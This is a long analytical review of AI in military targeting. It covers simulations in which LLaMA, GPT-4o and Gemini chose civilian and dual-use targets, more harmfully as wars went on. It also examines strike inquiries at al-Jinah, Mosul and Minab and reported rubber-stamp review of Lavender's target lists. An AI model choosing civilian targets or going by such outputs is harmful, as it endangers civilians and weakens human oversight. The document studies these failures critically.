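Every model attacked civilian targets, but in only a small share of the actions available to it. Six countries could each take up to three actions in each of fourteen turns, for a maximum of 252 actions per simulation. If they took all 252, LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about one action in seventy, and the share was higher if they took fewer. That would be a terrible error rate for choosing buildings to bomb, though a good one for recommending films.

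In simulations with any civilian strikes, each model averaged roughly four to five. The models differed mainly in how often a war included any such strikes, and less in how many it included once they began. This could be because the countries reacted to one another, so that one attack on a city provoked more. Gemini's average comes from only about five simulations. Statistically, Gemini made clearly fewer civilian strikes than LLaMA, but the data do not show a clear difference between GPT-4o and either of them on that measure.

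The choice of targets also got worse as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on three real attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value of the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asks a model for one decision would miss this drift. An officer who finds the software's first few recommendations sensible can therefore overestimate how much they tell her about later ones.

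The location of the crisis had no clear effect on civilian strikes, but it affected some choices of dual-use targets. Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use targets when the crisis was set in the Middle East than when it was set in the South China Sea, with the rest of the scenario unchanged. When it was set in Eastern Europe, Gemini chose 56 per cent more than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA chose 48 per cent more. The other regional comparisons showed no reliable difference, and Drinkall wants more simulations before anyone draws conclusions about regional bias.

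His design has other limits, most of which he acknowledges. Half of the listed actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The casualty values stayed the same regardless of the time of day or whether anyone gave a warning, so they are useful for ranking the models but not for predicting deaths. Military versions of the models may behave differently. No officers played the same game, so the results don't show whether people would have chosen fewer hospitals as targets.

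### Why a religious gathering is not the mosque

The "religious gathering" on that list is always a civilian target. Nobody is firing from it, so a model only has to follow the rule against bombing people at prayer. At the mosque, a model would have to distinguish the building, which may have become a military objective, from the people outside, who have not. It would also have to account for the fact that the status of both can change within minutes. A model could avoid attacking the religious gathering in every simulation and still handle the mosque badly.

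Drinkall describes another type of test, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. He considers refusal useful but insufficient, because much of war takes place in legal grey areas. An order to bomb a mosque full of worshippers should be easy to refuse. If the order includes the detail that four gunmen are firing from the upper window, an attack could be lawful, so refusal may be wrong, but immediate compliance is certainly wrong.

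A better test for shielded targets would describe the same scene several times and change one fact each time:

- The gunmen fire from the window, or they have left.
- The courtyard is empty, or it holds thirty people.
- The thirty came by choice, the gunmen forced them, or nobody knows.
- One of the gunmen holds a rifle, or he has dropped it and raised his hands.
- The platoon is trapped, or it has escaped.

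A good advisory model would change its recommendation when the gunmen left or surrendered, request missing information, and not assume that unknown people were volunteers. Testers could compare its answers with those of officers and lawyers. Statman and colleagues found no agreed answer on how much harm is acceptable, so testers could not mark a model's answers to that question as right or wrong. But they could do so for questions about surrender, doubt about civilian status and when a mosque regains its protection, because the law on these is clear enough.

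The tests should also include mislabelled targets. Drinkall's models were given targets that were already labelled, which makes an unlawful choice easy for a person to spot. Real software might label a balcony full of people as a firing position, and testers would have to check whether the model detects that the label conflicts with the other evidence.

### What people accept, and whom they blame

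Public attitudes affect what armies can do with these systems, but people's general opinions of AI are a poor guide to which military uses they would accept. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 46 per cent agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, and 43 per cent called it dangerous. The same person could hold both views, thinking that software recognises aircraft better than she does while fearing what governments will do with it. These answers don't show whether respondents would let a drone decide to kill, because Horowitz and Kahn did not ask them.

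To find out whether people object to a machine making the decision, researchers would have to separate who decides from the result. Half of the participants could read that an officer approved a strike on a mosque, and the other half that a drone chose it, with eleven deaths in both versions. If the second group objected more, the machine's role would explain the difference, since the number of deaths was the same. If some participants instead read that the drone had killed two people and the officer eleven, the researchers could measure how many more deaths people would accept to keep a person in charge.

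Blame for a strike on human shields needs its own comparison. Participants could read versions of the same strike in which the gunmen had forced people into the courtyard, people had volunteered as shields, or people just happened to be there. They should then rate the blame of the gunmen and the commander separately. Asking them to divide 100 points of blame between the two would assume that more blame for one means less for the other, which Haque rejects.

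### Comparing the results

The two advice experiments measured changes of mind differently. People switched in 23 per cent of all rounds in the aircraft experiment, while in Holbrook's drone experiment they reversed in about two-thirds of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Counting every round, Holbrook's participants reversed about 30 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 35 per cent online, which is closer to the aircraft result. The remaining difference could arise because participants in the aircraft experiment had practised with feedback and had some idea of their own ability, while those in the drone experiment never learned whether they were right.

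Both experiments found that people who trusted themselves less deferred more. This makes the disagreement about proportionality more worrying, because an officer who isn't sure whether eleven deaths would be excessive may welcome a screen that marks the strike "acceptable". Neither experiment tested this, because an aircraft's nationality and a remembered mark have right answers. People might hold to their moral judgement more firmly than to what they see, or they might be relieved to hand it over. An experiment could test this by giving officers randomly assigned recommendations about whether the expected harm was excessive and measuring whether their limits on acceptable harm moved towards them.

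The experiments' results should not be combined by arithmetic, for instance by multiplying LLaMA's rate of civilian strikes by the rate at which people accept bad advice, because they involve different kinds of error. If a program recommended attacking a "refugee camp", most officers would see the problem in the label, but Holbrook's participants had no means of seeing the errors they faced. A human check should therefore work much better against a plainly unlawful recommendation than against a false identification, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff blame false identification for most collateral damage incidents.

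True targets are also rarer in real targeting than in these tasks. Holbrook's participants saw equal numbers of enemy and ally marks, whereas nearly every window in a town is harmless. In an invented example, software scans 1,000 buildings, ten of which contain gunmen. It correctly flags 97 per cent of the buildings with gunmen and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives about ten correct alerts and thirty false ones, so three out of four alerts are wrong. An officer who accepted two-thirds of the alerts without checking would approve about twenty strikes on harmless buildings. An operator who had learned to trust advice in an experiment with equal numbers of enemies and allies would be badly prepared for so many false alerts.

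Participants made only ten or twelve decisions, whereas an operator may handle alerts for months. A long run of correct alerts could make her careless, and a run of false alarms could make her ignore a real one. In the laboratory, nobody's friends are under fire, no superior asks why the last strike took so long, and no court will examine the decision. It isn't clear whether these pressures would make people more or less careful. An officer who fears killing a child might check twice, but if she fears losing her platoon, she might welcome any recommendation to fire.

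Trials with serving personnel on realistic screens could reproduce the workload, the rarity of targets and the chain of command, but could not ethically involve real deaths. They would also leave out an enemy who adapts. Once gunmen learn what the software looks for, they may fire from deeper inside a room, where no camera can see the flash, or set off flashes in an empty building to draw a missile.

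## Inquiries into strikes on shielded people and religious sites

Two of the best documented strikes of this kind took place within a day of each other in March 2017. On the evening of the 16th, American aircraft bombed part of a mosque complex near al-Jinah, a village in northern Syria. The next morning, the US-led coalition against Islamic State (IS) bombed a house in the Iraqi city of Mosul that had two snipers upstairs and more than a hundred civilians below. People made both decisions, and investigators later reconstructed much of what those people knew at the time.

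### The mosque complex at al-Jinah

The American account comes mainly from Brigadier General Paul Bontrager, who led the military's investigation and briefed reporters that June. Airwars (2017), a group that monitors civilian casualties, published the transcript.

According to Bontrager, intelligence had indicated since 14 March that al-Qaeda leaders would soon meet. On the afternoon of the 16th, surveillance showed people gathering in the expected building, and the force began dynamic targeting. A strike cell, the team that assembles information for the officer with target engagement authority, confirmed the target, and the officer approved the attack. F-15s dropped ten bombs on the building, and a drone fired two missiles outside it.

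The officer did not know that the building was part of a religious complex, or that the small building beside it was a mosque. Some of the intelligence staff had recognised the small mosque but had not added it to the no-strike list. Others suspected that the two larger buildings, which Bontrager described as unfinished, were also religious, but did not speak up. A few key people changed shifts in the last hours without passing on everything they knew, and the team had too few experienced sceptics to challenge its conclusions.

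If the officer had known, the decision would have gone to a higher level. Bontrager called the failure preventable but said the strike was lawful because al-Qaeda was using the building. He could not say whether better information would have changed the outcome. His team found no negligence and recommended no reprimands, but recommended protecting unfinished buildings according to their intended use.

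The Pentagon originally said that its forces deliberately avoided the small mosque. Oakford (2017) points out that this is hard to reconcile with an approving officer who did not know the building was a mosque. Perhaps someone else in the chain knew and planned the strike to avoid it.

### Who was inside

Outside investigators described a very different gathering. For *Attack on the Omar Ibn al-Khatab Mosque*, Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed 14 people by phone, including four who had been in the mosque. The four said about 300 people had come for the mosque's weekly Thursday religious lecture. The lecture had just ended and people were waiting for the night prayer, due at 7:09 p.m., when the bombs fell at about 6:55. A US spokesman had said that evening prayers were over, which was true of the sunset prayer but not of the night prayer.

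Rescue workers recovered 38 bodies, including those of five children. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2017) gives the same death toll and adds 26 injured. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported between 42 and 49 deaths at different times. Bontrager estimated that the strike had killed about two dozen men at an al-Qaeda meeting and hit one probable civilian, whom he identified only by small stature. The officer who approved the strike had known about this person and considered the expected harm proportionate.

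Human Rights Watch found no evidence of an al-Qaeda meeting. Forensic Architecture's *Airstrikes on the al-Jinah Mosque* (2017) reconstructs the building from photographs and interviews, including one with its designer. The building had few internal doors and was open to the public, so the investigators thought a meeting of senior al-Qaeda members there was unlikely. Because militants can attend a public lecture, the layout is better evidence that the attackers should have expected civilians than that no militants were present.

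The UN commission found no support for the American claim either, but could not rule out that some members of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a militant coalition led by al-Qaeda's former Syrian branch, had attended. If a few militants were among 300 worshippers, the officer's proportionality assessment was badly wrong, because he had taken only one possible civilian into account.

### The legal dispute over al-Jinah

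The UN commission concluded that US forces had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. In *The UNHRC Commission of Inquiry on Syria Misapplies the Law*, Reeves and Narramore (2017), both US Army officers, argued that the commission had applied a duty about how to attack to the question of whether to attack at all. They also argued that the law judges a commander by what he reasonably knew at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic Rule, and that what villagers later said about the dead was therefore irrelevant. They added that the commission had not seen the intelligence behind the decision.

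They are right that outsiders could not tell whether the officer's belief in an al-Qaeda meeting was reasonable. But the commission also criticised the team for not finding out what the building was, and verifying the target is a separate duty under Article 57. The commission's conclusion would have been stronger if it had expressly relied on that duty, because ignorance is a poor defence for an officer if he could have learned the answer by asking his own staff.

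The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon says deadly airstrike in Syria was legal and on-target* (2017) reports that analysts watched the site for three days, but the UN commission found that the team did no additional verification of what went on there during that time. The two accounts are compatible if the analysts were watching for a meeting and never asked what else people used the building for. Bontrager himself warned that labelling a target dynamic speeds everything up and can cause a rush to the obvious answer, though the building was a fixed site even if the meeting was fleeting.

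### The house in Mosul al-Jadida

The Mosul strike went through more hands. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, reconstructed the approval for the coalition:

1. Iraqi observers saw two IS snipers firing at Iraqi soldiers from the second storey of a house.
2. Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved a request for an air strike.
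3. An Iraqi air controller and coalition advisers planned it.
4. The coalition's strike cell in Erbil checked intelligence on the enemy and past reports of civilians in the area, and compared weapons.
5. The officer with target engagement authority approved one 500-pound guided bomb, with a delayed fuse to limit the damage.

The house collapsed, killing the snipers, 101 civilians inside and four more next door. Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that IS had stored on the second storey, and that these amounted to more than four times the explosive content of the bomb. Specialists found residues that did not match the bomb, and a crater some distance from where the bomb had hit. They concluded that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building.

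Nobody in the approval chain knew about the civilians. IS fighters had driven families from their homes, and a well-known neighbour had invited the families into his house. Iraqi soldiers had been watching the area for three days, but neither they nor the coalition's surveillance detected anyone going in. Fighters had knocked holes in the walls between houses so that they could move unseen, and some families may have used the holes too.

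Estimates of the toll from the Mosul air strike vary widely. According to Airwars, the Iraqi military first put it at 61 deaths, while Iraqi civil defence workers reported at least 137 bodies. The coalition confirmed 105 civilian deaths and could not account for another 36 people. Journalists reported higher figures, including up to 240 deaths in *US-led coalition Mosul air strike killed up to 240 Iraqi civilians* (Dearden, 2017). Some local claims exceeded 500, though Airwars thinks these may combine several days of violence in the neighbourhood.

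The civilians may have been passive shields, if the snipers chose the house because people were inside. Isler found that IS fighters knew about the civilians, and survivors told Dearden that militants had used homes despite residents' pleas. But neither fact proves why the snipers chose this house, which also gave them a good firing position.

### Whether the Mosul strike was excessive

Isler found the strike lawful because the officer expected damage only to the second storey and could not have predicted the explosives or the people. Amnesty International argued that using a 500-pound bomb against two snipers was clearly too dangerous, whether or not anything else exploded.

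The disagreement depends partly on what the officer should have assumed about an apparently empty house. Isler's account gives some reasons to think it was empty, including the evictions and three days of observation. But the coalition had watched IS force families out, and those families had to go somewhere. Amnesty International notes in its wider report on west Mosul that planes had dropped leaflets telling residents to stay at home. People who followed that advice would have been invisible from the air, so seeing nobody was weak evidence that the house was empty.

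It also matters what the bomb would have done without the hidden explosives. If the coalition's engineers are right, many people on the lower floors might have survived. A resident of another neighbourhood told Amnesty International that strikes aimed at snipers would destroy entire two-storey houses. His experience is a reason to doubt the engineers' estimate, but it doesn't show what would have happened to this house.

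Amnesty International's criticism of the assumption about civilians seems stronger than its claim that the danger was clearly excessive. An officer who believes no civilians are in a house has no civilian harm to weigh, so the proportionality test does not protect the people inside. The pace of operations made a closer look less likely, because this strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements in support of Iraqi forces that day.

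### A mosque at prayer, and targets that had gone

Amnesty International documented 45 attacks in west Mosul that it attributed to Iraqi or coalition forces. One closely resembles the invented case of the four gunmen. On or around 20 February 2017, up to five rockets struck the Khaled Ibn al-Waleed mosque while 60 to 70 people were praying. A witness said that one or two IS fighters were praying among them and that a car belonging to the group's religious police was parked outside. He said he saw at least four bodies.

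The fighters may have been lawful targets, but men at prayer are not obviously using a mosque for military action. The building may therefore have kept its protection, unlike a mosque with gunmen at the window. No published record shows who approved the attack or what that person knew, so the attackers may have had information the witness did not.

In other cases, the fighters had apparently left before the strike. Around 20 March, a truck with a mounted machine gun drove away from two houses in the al-Tenak neighbourhood. At least 40 minutes later, an explosion destroyed both houses and killed 11 civilians. A month later, in al-Thawra, an IS fighter walked through a house where 104 people were sheltering. A strike hit the house an hour after he left, killing two and injuring almost everyone else.

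Amnesty International had to infer what the attackers were aiming at, so its reconstructions are less certain than the official one for Mosul al-Jadida. If the reconstructions are right, someone should have cancelled the attacks. Residents had noticed the delay. One man said that when fighters finished shooting from a roof, his neighbours would gather their families and run, because a strike usually followed about fifteen minutes later.

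### Religious sites in Gaza

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2025), written by a different commission from the one on Syria, covers Israeli attacks on schools and on religious and cultural sites. According to the United Nations' summary, *Israeli attacks on educational, religious and cultural sites* (2025), the commission found that Israel had destroyed more than half of the religious and cultural sites in Gaza and that its forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of extermination. BusinessWorld's *Israel commits extermination in Gaza by killing in schools, UN experts say* (2025) quotes Navi Pillay, who chaired the commission, as describing a concerted campaign to obliterate Palestinian life in Gaza.

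The United Nations has not described the damage consistently. The title of a video accompanying the report on UN Human Rights Council business refers to sites that Israeli forces "damaged", not destroyed. The difference matters because a damaged mosque, such as one with broken windows, may still be in use.

Israel disengaged from the Human Rights Council before the report came out, according to Arab News' *Israel commits ‘extermination’ in Gaza by killing in schools, UN experts say*. Israel has long accused the council of bias and says Hamas operates from mosques, schools and other civilian buildings.

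Proof that Hamas was using a mosque would support an attack on that mosque at that time, subject to the other rules, but not an attack on another mosque nearby. The overall share of damaged sites cannot show which strikes were unlawful, but it raises a question that individual cases might not. If more than half of all religious and cultural sites suffered serious damage, either military use of them was extraordinarily common or the law did very little to protect them. To find out which, investigators would need the approval records for individual strikes, which the Israeli military holds.

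### An attack that a crowd stopped

In November 2006, the Israeli military telephoned a warning that it was about to bomb the home of Mohammed Baroud, a militant commander in Gaza's Jabaliya refugee camp. In response, hundreds of Palestinians filled the house, its roof and the street outside. The military called off the strike, saying it did so because of the people there.

No public record appears to name the officer who stopped the strike or explain how the military made the decision. Several circumstances made stopping easier than in Mosul. The warning gave people time to gather, the crowd was in plain view, and no weapon was in the air yet. Nobody was firing from the house, so Israeli soldiers were not in danger while an officer reconsidered.

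The volunteers on the roof stopped the strike only because the Israeli military was unwilling to kill them, whether for legal, moral or political reasons. In Mosul al-Jadida, the families had hidden indoors for safety, so nobody took them into account. A crowd used as cover is safest where the attacker can see it, and this may encourage armed groups to put people on roofs.

### Whether a machine would have helped

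The failures in these strikes differ enough that software would probably have helped with some and made others worse. The last column of the table is inference, since no inquiry tested it.

| What went wrong | Where | Likely effect of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had information that did not reach the approving officer | Al-Jinah | Help, if it could search their messages |
| The no-strike list omitted a religious site | Al-Jinah | Harm, if it trusted the list |
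| Nobody saw the civilians | Mosul al-Jadida | Little difference, or harm |
| The target had left | Al-Tenak, al-Thawra | Help, if it kept watching |
| Critics judged the expected harm excessive | Mosul al-Jadida | No difference, or harm |

After the strike at al-Jinah, Bontrager's team went through emails, documents and chat messages. Software could have searched the same material beforehand and warned the officer that a colleague had called the neighbouring building a mosque. It could also have compared the planned strike time with local prayer times. It could not have found suspicions that people kept to themselves, and the officer would still have had to read the warning.

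A program that checked only the no-strike list would have reported no problem. That might have been worse than no check, because the officer could have taken it as confirmation. Image recognition could also have missed the mosque, since it had no dome or minaret. Software that tracked movements over several weeks might have detected a crowd every Thursday, but it could have labelled the crowd as either a congregation or a regular meeting of militants, because the pattern would fit both.

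In Mosul, software might have helped by counting the evicted families and warning that they had not left the district. Without such a warning, a program would probably have estimated zero civilians. An autonomous weapon designed to turn away whenever it detected people would also have attacked the house.

Machines have the clearest advantage against targets that move. A system that followed the truck in al-Tenak could have cancelled the strike once the truck drove away. But if the system had allowed a strike while the truck was still parked outside the houses, the families inside might have died anyway. Faster targeting protects civilians only when the fighters are the reason to strike and the weapon would not harm the people nearby.

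A computer program could have suggested a smaller weapon, but it could not have settled whether attacking two snipers justified the danger to people in a crowded house. It could also have shortened an already hurried process, leaving less time for anyone to ask who was downstairs.

The rooftop gathering in Jabaliya is the easiest case for a machine, because a camera can detect hundreds of people in the open. A drone programmed to break off an attack near people would probably have spared them. An officer could do the same and also decide whether the house was worth attacking later.

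### What inquiries can and cannot establish

At al-Jinah, no investigator had all the evidence. Bontrager had the surveillance video and the intelligence, but his team neither visited the site nor spoke to anyone there apart from members of the unit that carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch and the UN commission had witness accounts but not the intelligence, and the Syrian government had refused the commission entry to the country. In Mosul, a coalition team could take samples from the ruins, so its explanation of the collapse is much more detailed.

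Military investigators have a reason to protect their own side. Bontrager had played no part in the strike, but he reported to the commander who had appointed him, and the Pentagon did not publish his full report. Still, only an internal inquiry could have revealed that some staff had recognised the mosque. Bontrager's admissions deserve considerable weight because they embarrassed the military, but his confidence that the dead were al-Qaeda members deserves less because nobody outside the military could check the evidence for it.

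Witness accounts can also be incomplete, because people in an area under militant control may be afraid to mention fighters or may not have recognised them. Human Rights Watch searched social media for information about the people killed and found no sign that they belonged to an armed group. This is useful but weak evidence, since fighters may keep their membership off their profiles.

Hindsight causes a different problem, because everyone who reads about the Mosul strike knows that more than a hundred people were in the house, which makes the officer's assumption look reckless. Investigators have to put that knowledge aside and ask what he knew or could feasibly have found out. They should still use some of what was learned later. The messages that Bontrager's team found after the strike existed before it, so they are good evidence of what the officer could have learned.

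The strikes that receive this attention are also unusual. Amnesty International considered the Mosul al-Jadida strike exceptional only because its death toll was high and because the US military investigated it and disclosed the findings. Amnesty documented 45 attacks that killed at least 426 civilians. Airwars estimated that Iraqi and coalition attacks in west Mosul may have killed as many as 5,805 civilians between February and June 2017. For most of those deaths, no inquiry will ever establish who approved the attack.

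Attacks that officers decide against leave even less evidence. The Jabaliya case became public because hundreds of people were standing on and around the house. If an officer sees children on a screen and holds fire, there are no casualties to record and usually nobody complains. Suppose two units each carry out 100 strikes and kill civilians in five of them, but one also called off 200 attacks because people were nearby, while the other called off two. Their published records would look the same, although the first unit showed far more restraint.

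Armies could record every attack they cancel, with the reason and the time someone noticed the problem. Without such records, nobody can calculate how often human judgement prevents a bad strike, or test whether a machine would have stopped the same strikes.

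## What is known of machine-assisted and autonomous attacks

After the strikes at al-Jinah and in Mosul, military investigators reviewed internal records and published some of what they found. No armed force appears to have published a comparable account of an attack on a target that AI software proposed, or of one in which a weapon selected its own target. The public evidence about such attacks consists of official statements, a few documents, what named and unnamed people have told reporters, and inferences from wreckage and satellite images.

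None of these kinds of evidence is always more reliable than the others. A named expert may know nothing about the particular strike. An unnamed officer may have been at the screen, but outsiders cannot question him again. An official statement shows what a government is prepared to defend, which may be its rules rather than its practice.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender is an Israeli program that scores people by how closely they resemble known militants. Most public knowledge of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine identified only by an initial. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. By their account, the process in the first weeks of the Gaza war ran roughly as follows:

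1. Lavender derived the typical features of militants from a dataset that also included some civil defence workers.
2. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.
3. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point, and so did their homes.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.
5. Aircraft bombed the home, usually at night. Software had estimated how many civilians lived there.

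The officers told +972 Magazine that the army knew Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The reported check could catch very few of those mistakes. It would remove a woman whom Lavender had flagged in error, but not a male civil defence worker. The officers did not have to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, and one of them described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

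According to IMEMC's summary of the investigation, the military raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill in a strike, and the automated estimates of how many were in each house were inaccurate. Houses were sometimes struck when the target was away, because nobody had checked in real time. The reported limit of 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking target would therefore have given little protection, since an officer could approve a strike with an estimated death toll within the limit and still kill a larger family.

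A man who sleeps at home is not using his family to prevent an attack, so they would not normally be human shields. If the army waits until he is there because he is easier to find, it has chosen to attack him among civilians. Article 57 requires attackers to consider whether another time or method would endanger fewer people.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI*, but it disputes the part that people played. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the military says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

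This statement describes what analysts must do, so it could be true even if analysts did much less. +972 Magazine's sources contradicted it more directly when they said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring a thorough check. The army may have tightened its procedures after the first weeks. The orders in force in October 2023 would show whether such a check was required, but they are not public.

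Even on the officers' account, a person approved each name, but earlier choices did most to determine who died. Without having to consider any particular man, people had already picked the score above which a man became a target, allowed officers to accept the list without examining the evidence, and set the limit on civilian deaths. The officer who approved a name had 20 seconds to consider the man and almost nothing to check.

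The Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, so it is closer to the case of the mosque. *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War* (Alex, 2024) discusses it alongside Lavender as a means of increasing the number of attacks. An unnamed Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. No public record appears to show how long officers spent on the Gospel's proposals, or whether a strike on any particular mosque began with one. Checking only that a target is the right type of building would be useless, because a mosque that fighters left last week looks the same as one they are using now.

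The evidence on approval times seems to have grown little since 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, still relies on +972 Magazine's investigation for the 20-second figure. It also cites the organisation's earlier work, which found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding supports the officers' doubts about accuracy, but it doesn't show how any of them reviewed targets.

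### The school in Minab

American officials have been more open about using AI in Iran. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 data sources. Anthropic's Claude works with it to point out places of interest to intelligence officers but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

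On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school's legal status had changed in the opposite direction from the mosque's. It stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

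The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. Just Security notes that munitions experts found fragments consistent with a Tomahawk missile, and that no other country in the conflict is known to operate them. In March, unnamed sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might have caused the strike. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Agreement between news organisations is weaker evidence when all their sources are anonymous, because their reporters may have spoken to the same few officials.

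The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September article based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds a detail about the age of the images, taken from earlier reporting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays another claim, which three sources made to CNN. The table sorts the reported failures by kind.

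| Reported failure | Kind of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The main targeting database still listed the school as a Guard facility | Data supplied by people | Unnamed officials, in several outlets |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database | Data supplied by people | Unnamed officials |
| Staff used satellite images about seven years old | Data supplied by people | Press report relayed by the Free Press Journal |
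| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Too much reliance on software | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Officials ignored warnings to verify old intelligence again | People disregarding software | CNN's three unnamed sources |
| No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Staffing and planning | Unnamed officials |
| A program mistook the school for a military building | Software error | No public evidence |

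### Whether AI caused the strike

The first explanations of the school strike in Minab, Iran, attributed it to people rather than software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed those who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. His claim about the cause rests on unnamed sources. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, but only on training and the risk of relying too much on machines.

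Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the missiles in the Iran school strike had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). This was an informed inference, since he knows how such failures happen but had no inside knowledge of this one.

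These explanations are probably right that no program misread an image of the school, but they present human error and AI as alternatives. The officials who spoke in September described both in the same chain of events. People left a wrong entry in the database, and that entry went into Maven with other potential targets. The site then came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, assumed that the software would have caught such a mistake. This is a kind of automation bias, though the software may never have had such a check.

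A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. That may be correct under the contract, but people familiar with the contracts said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven, or if they covered only the age of the intelligence and staff expected Maven to notice contradictions as well. Better software would address a missing warning, but ignored warnings call for a rule that nobody may approve the target until someone has dealt with them.

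Time pressure contributed in either case. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Human Rights Watch rejects self-imposed time pressure as an excuse, much as the ICRC does for fast weapons. The argument is especially strong at Minab, because the school had stood behind its own wall for nine years and was not a fleeting target.

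The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. If such a review takes half an hour, a thousand targets would need 500 hours, which is 50 hours each for a team of ten or more than twelve working weeks for one person. It is unclear whether a review would have revealed the mistake, but mapping the civilian surroundings was part of the team's job.

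Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters commonly work with outdated imagery, and that the first images are "just the start". An outdated record is therefore a separate problem from the decision to rely on it. Every large database contains old entries, which is why the law requires someone to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The law presumes that a school is in civilian use when there is doubt, but this does not protect the school if the database gives the officer no reason to doubt that it is a military target.

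Software might well have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search, or a comparison of new satellite images with old ones, would have revealed the school. Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person familiar with the work. Outsiders can't check that claim. If it is true, the same company's software can speed up the approval of a bad target or prevent it, depending on what the military uses it to look for.

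### What the UN mission found in Iran

A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike was a war crime because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they were hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile meant for the Guard compound next door.

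The mission says US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials attributed the attack to an old database entry that nobody had corrected. Both may have played a part. But if there was a recent tip about a commander, somebody was thinking about this particular site shortly before the attack, which makes it harder to explain why nobody looked at a current image. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report without addressing this point in their published remarks.

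The mission's other finding against US forces concerns an attack the same day on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, which it attributes to American missiles that scatter tungsten pellets. Gulf News reports 22 civilians killed, while the Straits Times reports 22 people killed or injured. Centcom says it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. No public evidence shows how the attacker chose the target, so there is no basis for saying whether Maven contributed.

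Neither of these sites was religious. No strike on a mosque in Iran appears to have produced public evidence about AI comparable to that from Minab.

### Drones that may choose their own targets

Lavender and Maven advise people. Whether weapons have already attacked people without a human decision is more disputed, and two news reports on the November 2026 Geneva talks gave different impressions. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report, reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts think weapons able to choose targets and kill are months away. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that forces have already deployed drones able to strike independently in some instances, though not widely.

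These accounts conflict partly because they define autonomy differently. The Harpy already selects the radar it hits, so the claim that autonomous weapons are "months away" can only be true of a narrower category, such as weapons that pick out people or vehicles in a town. A drone may also be able to attack independently even if its users have never let it do so.

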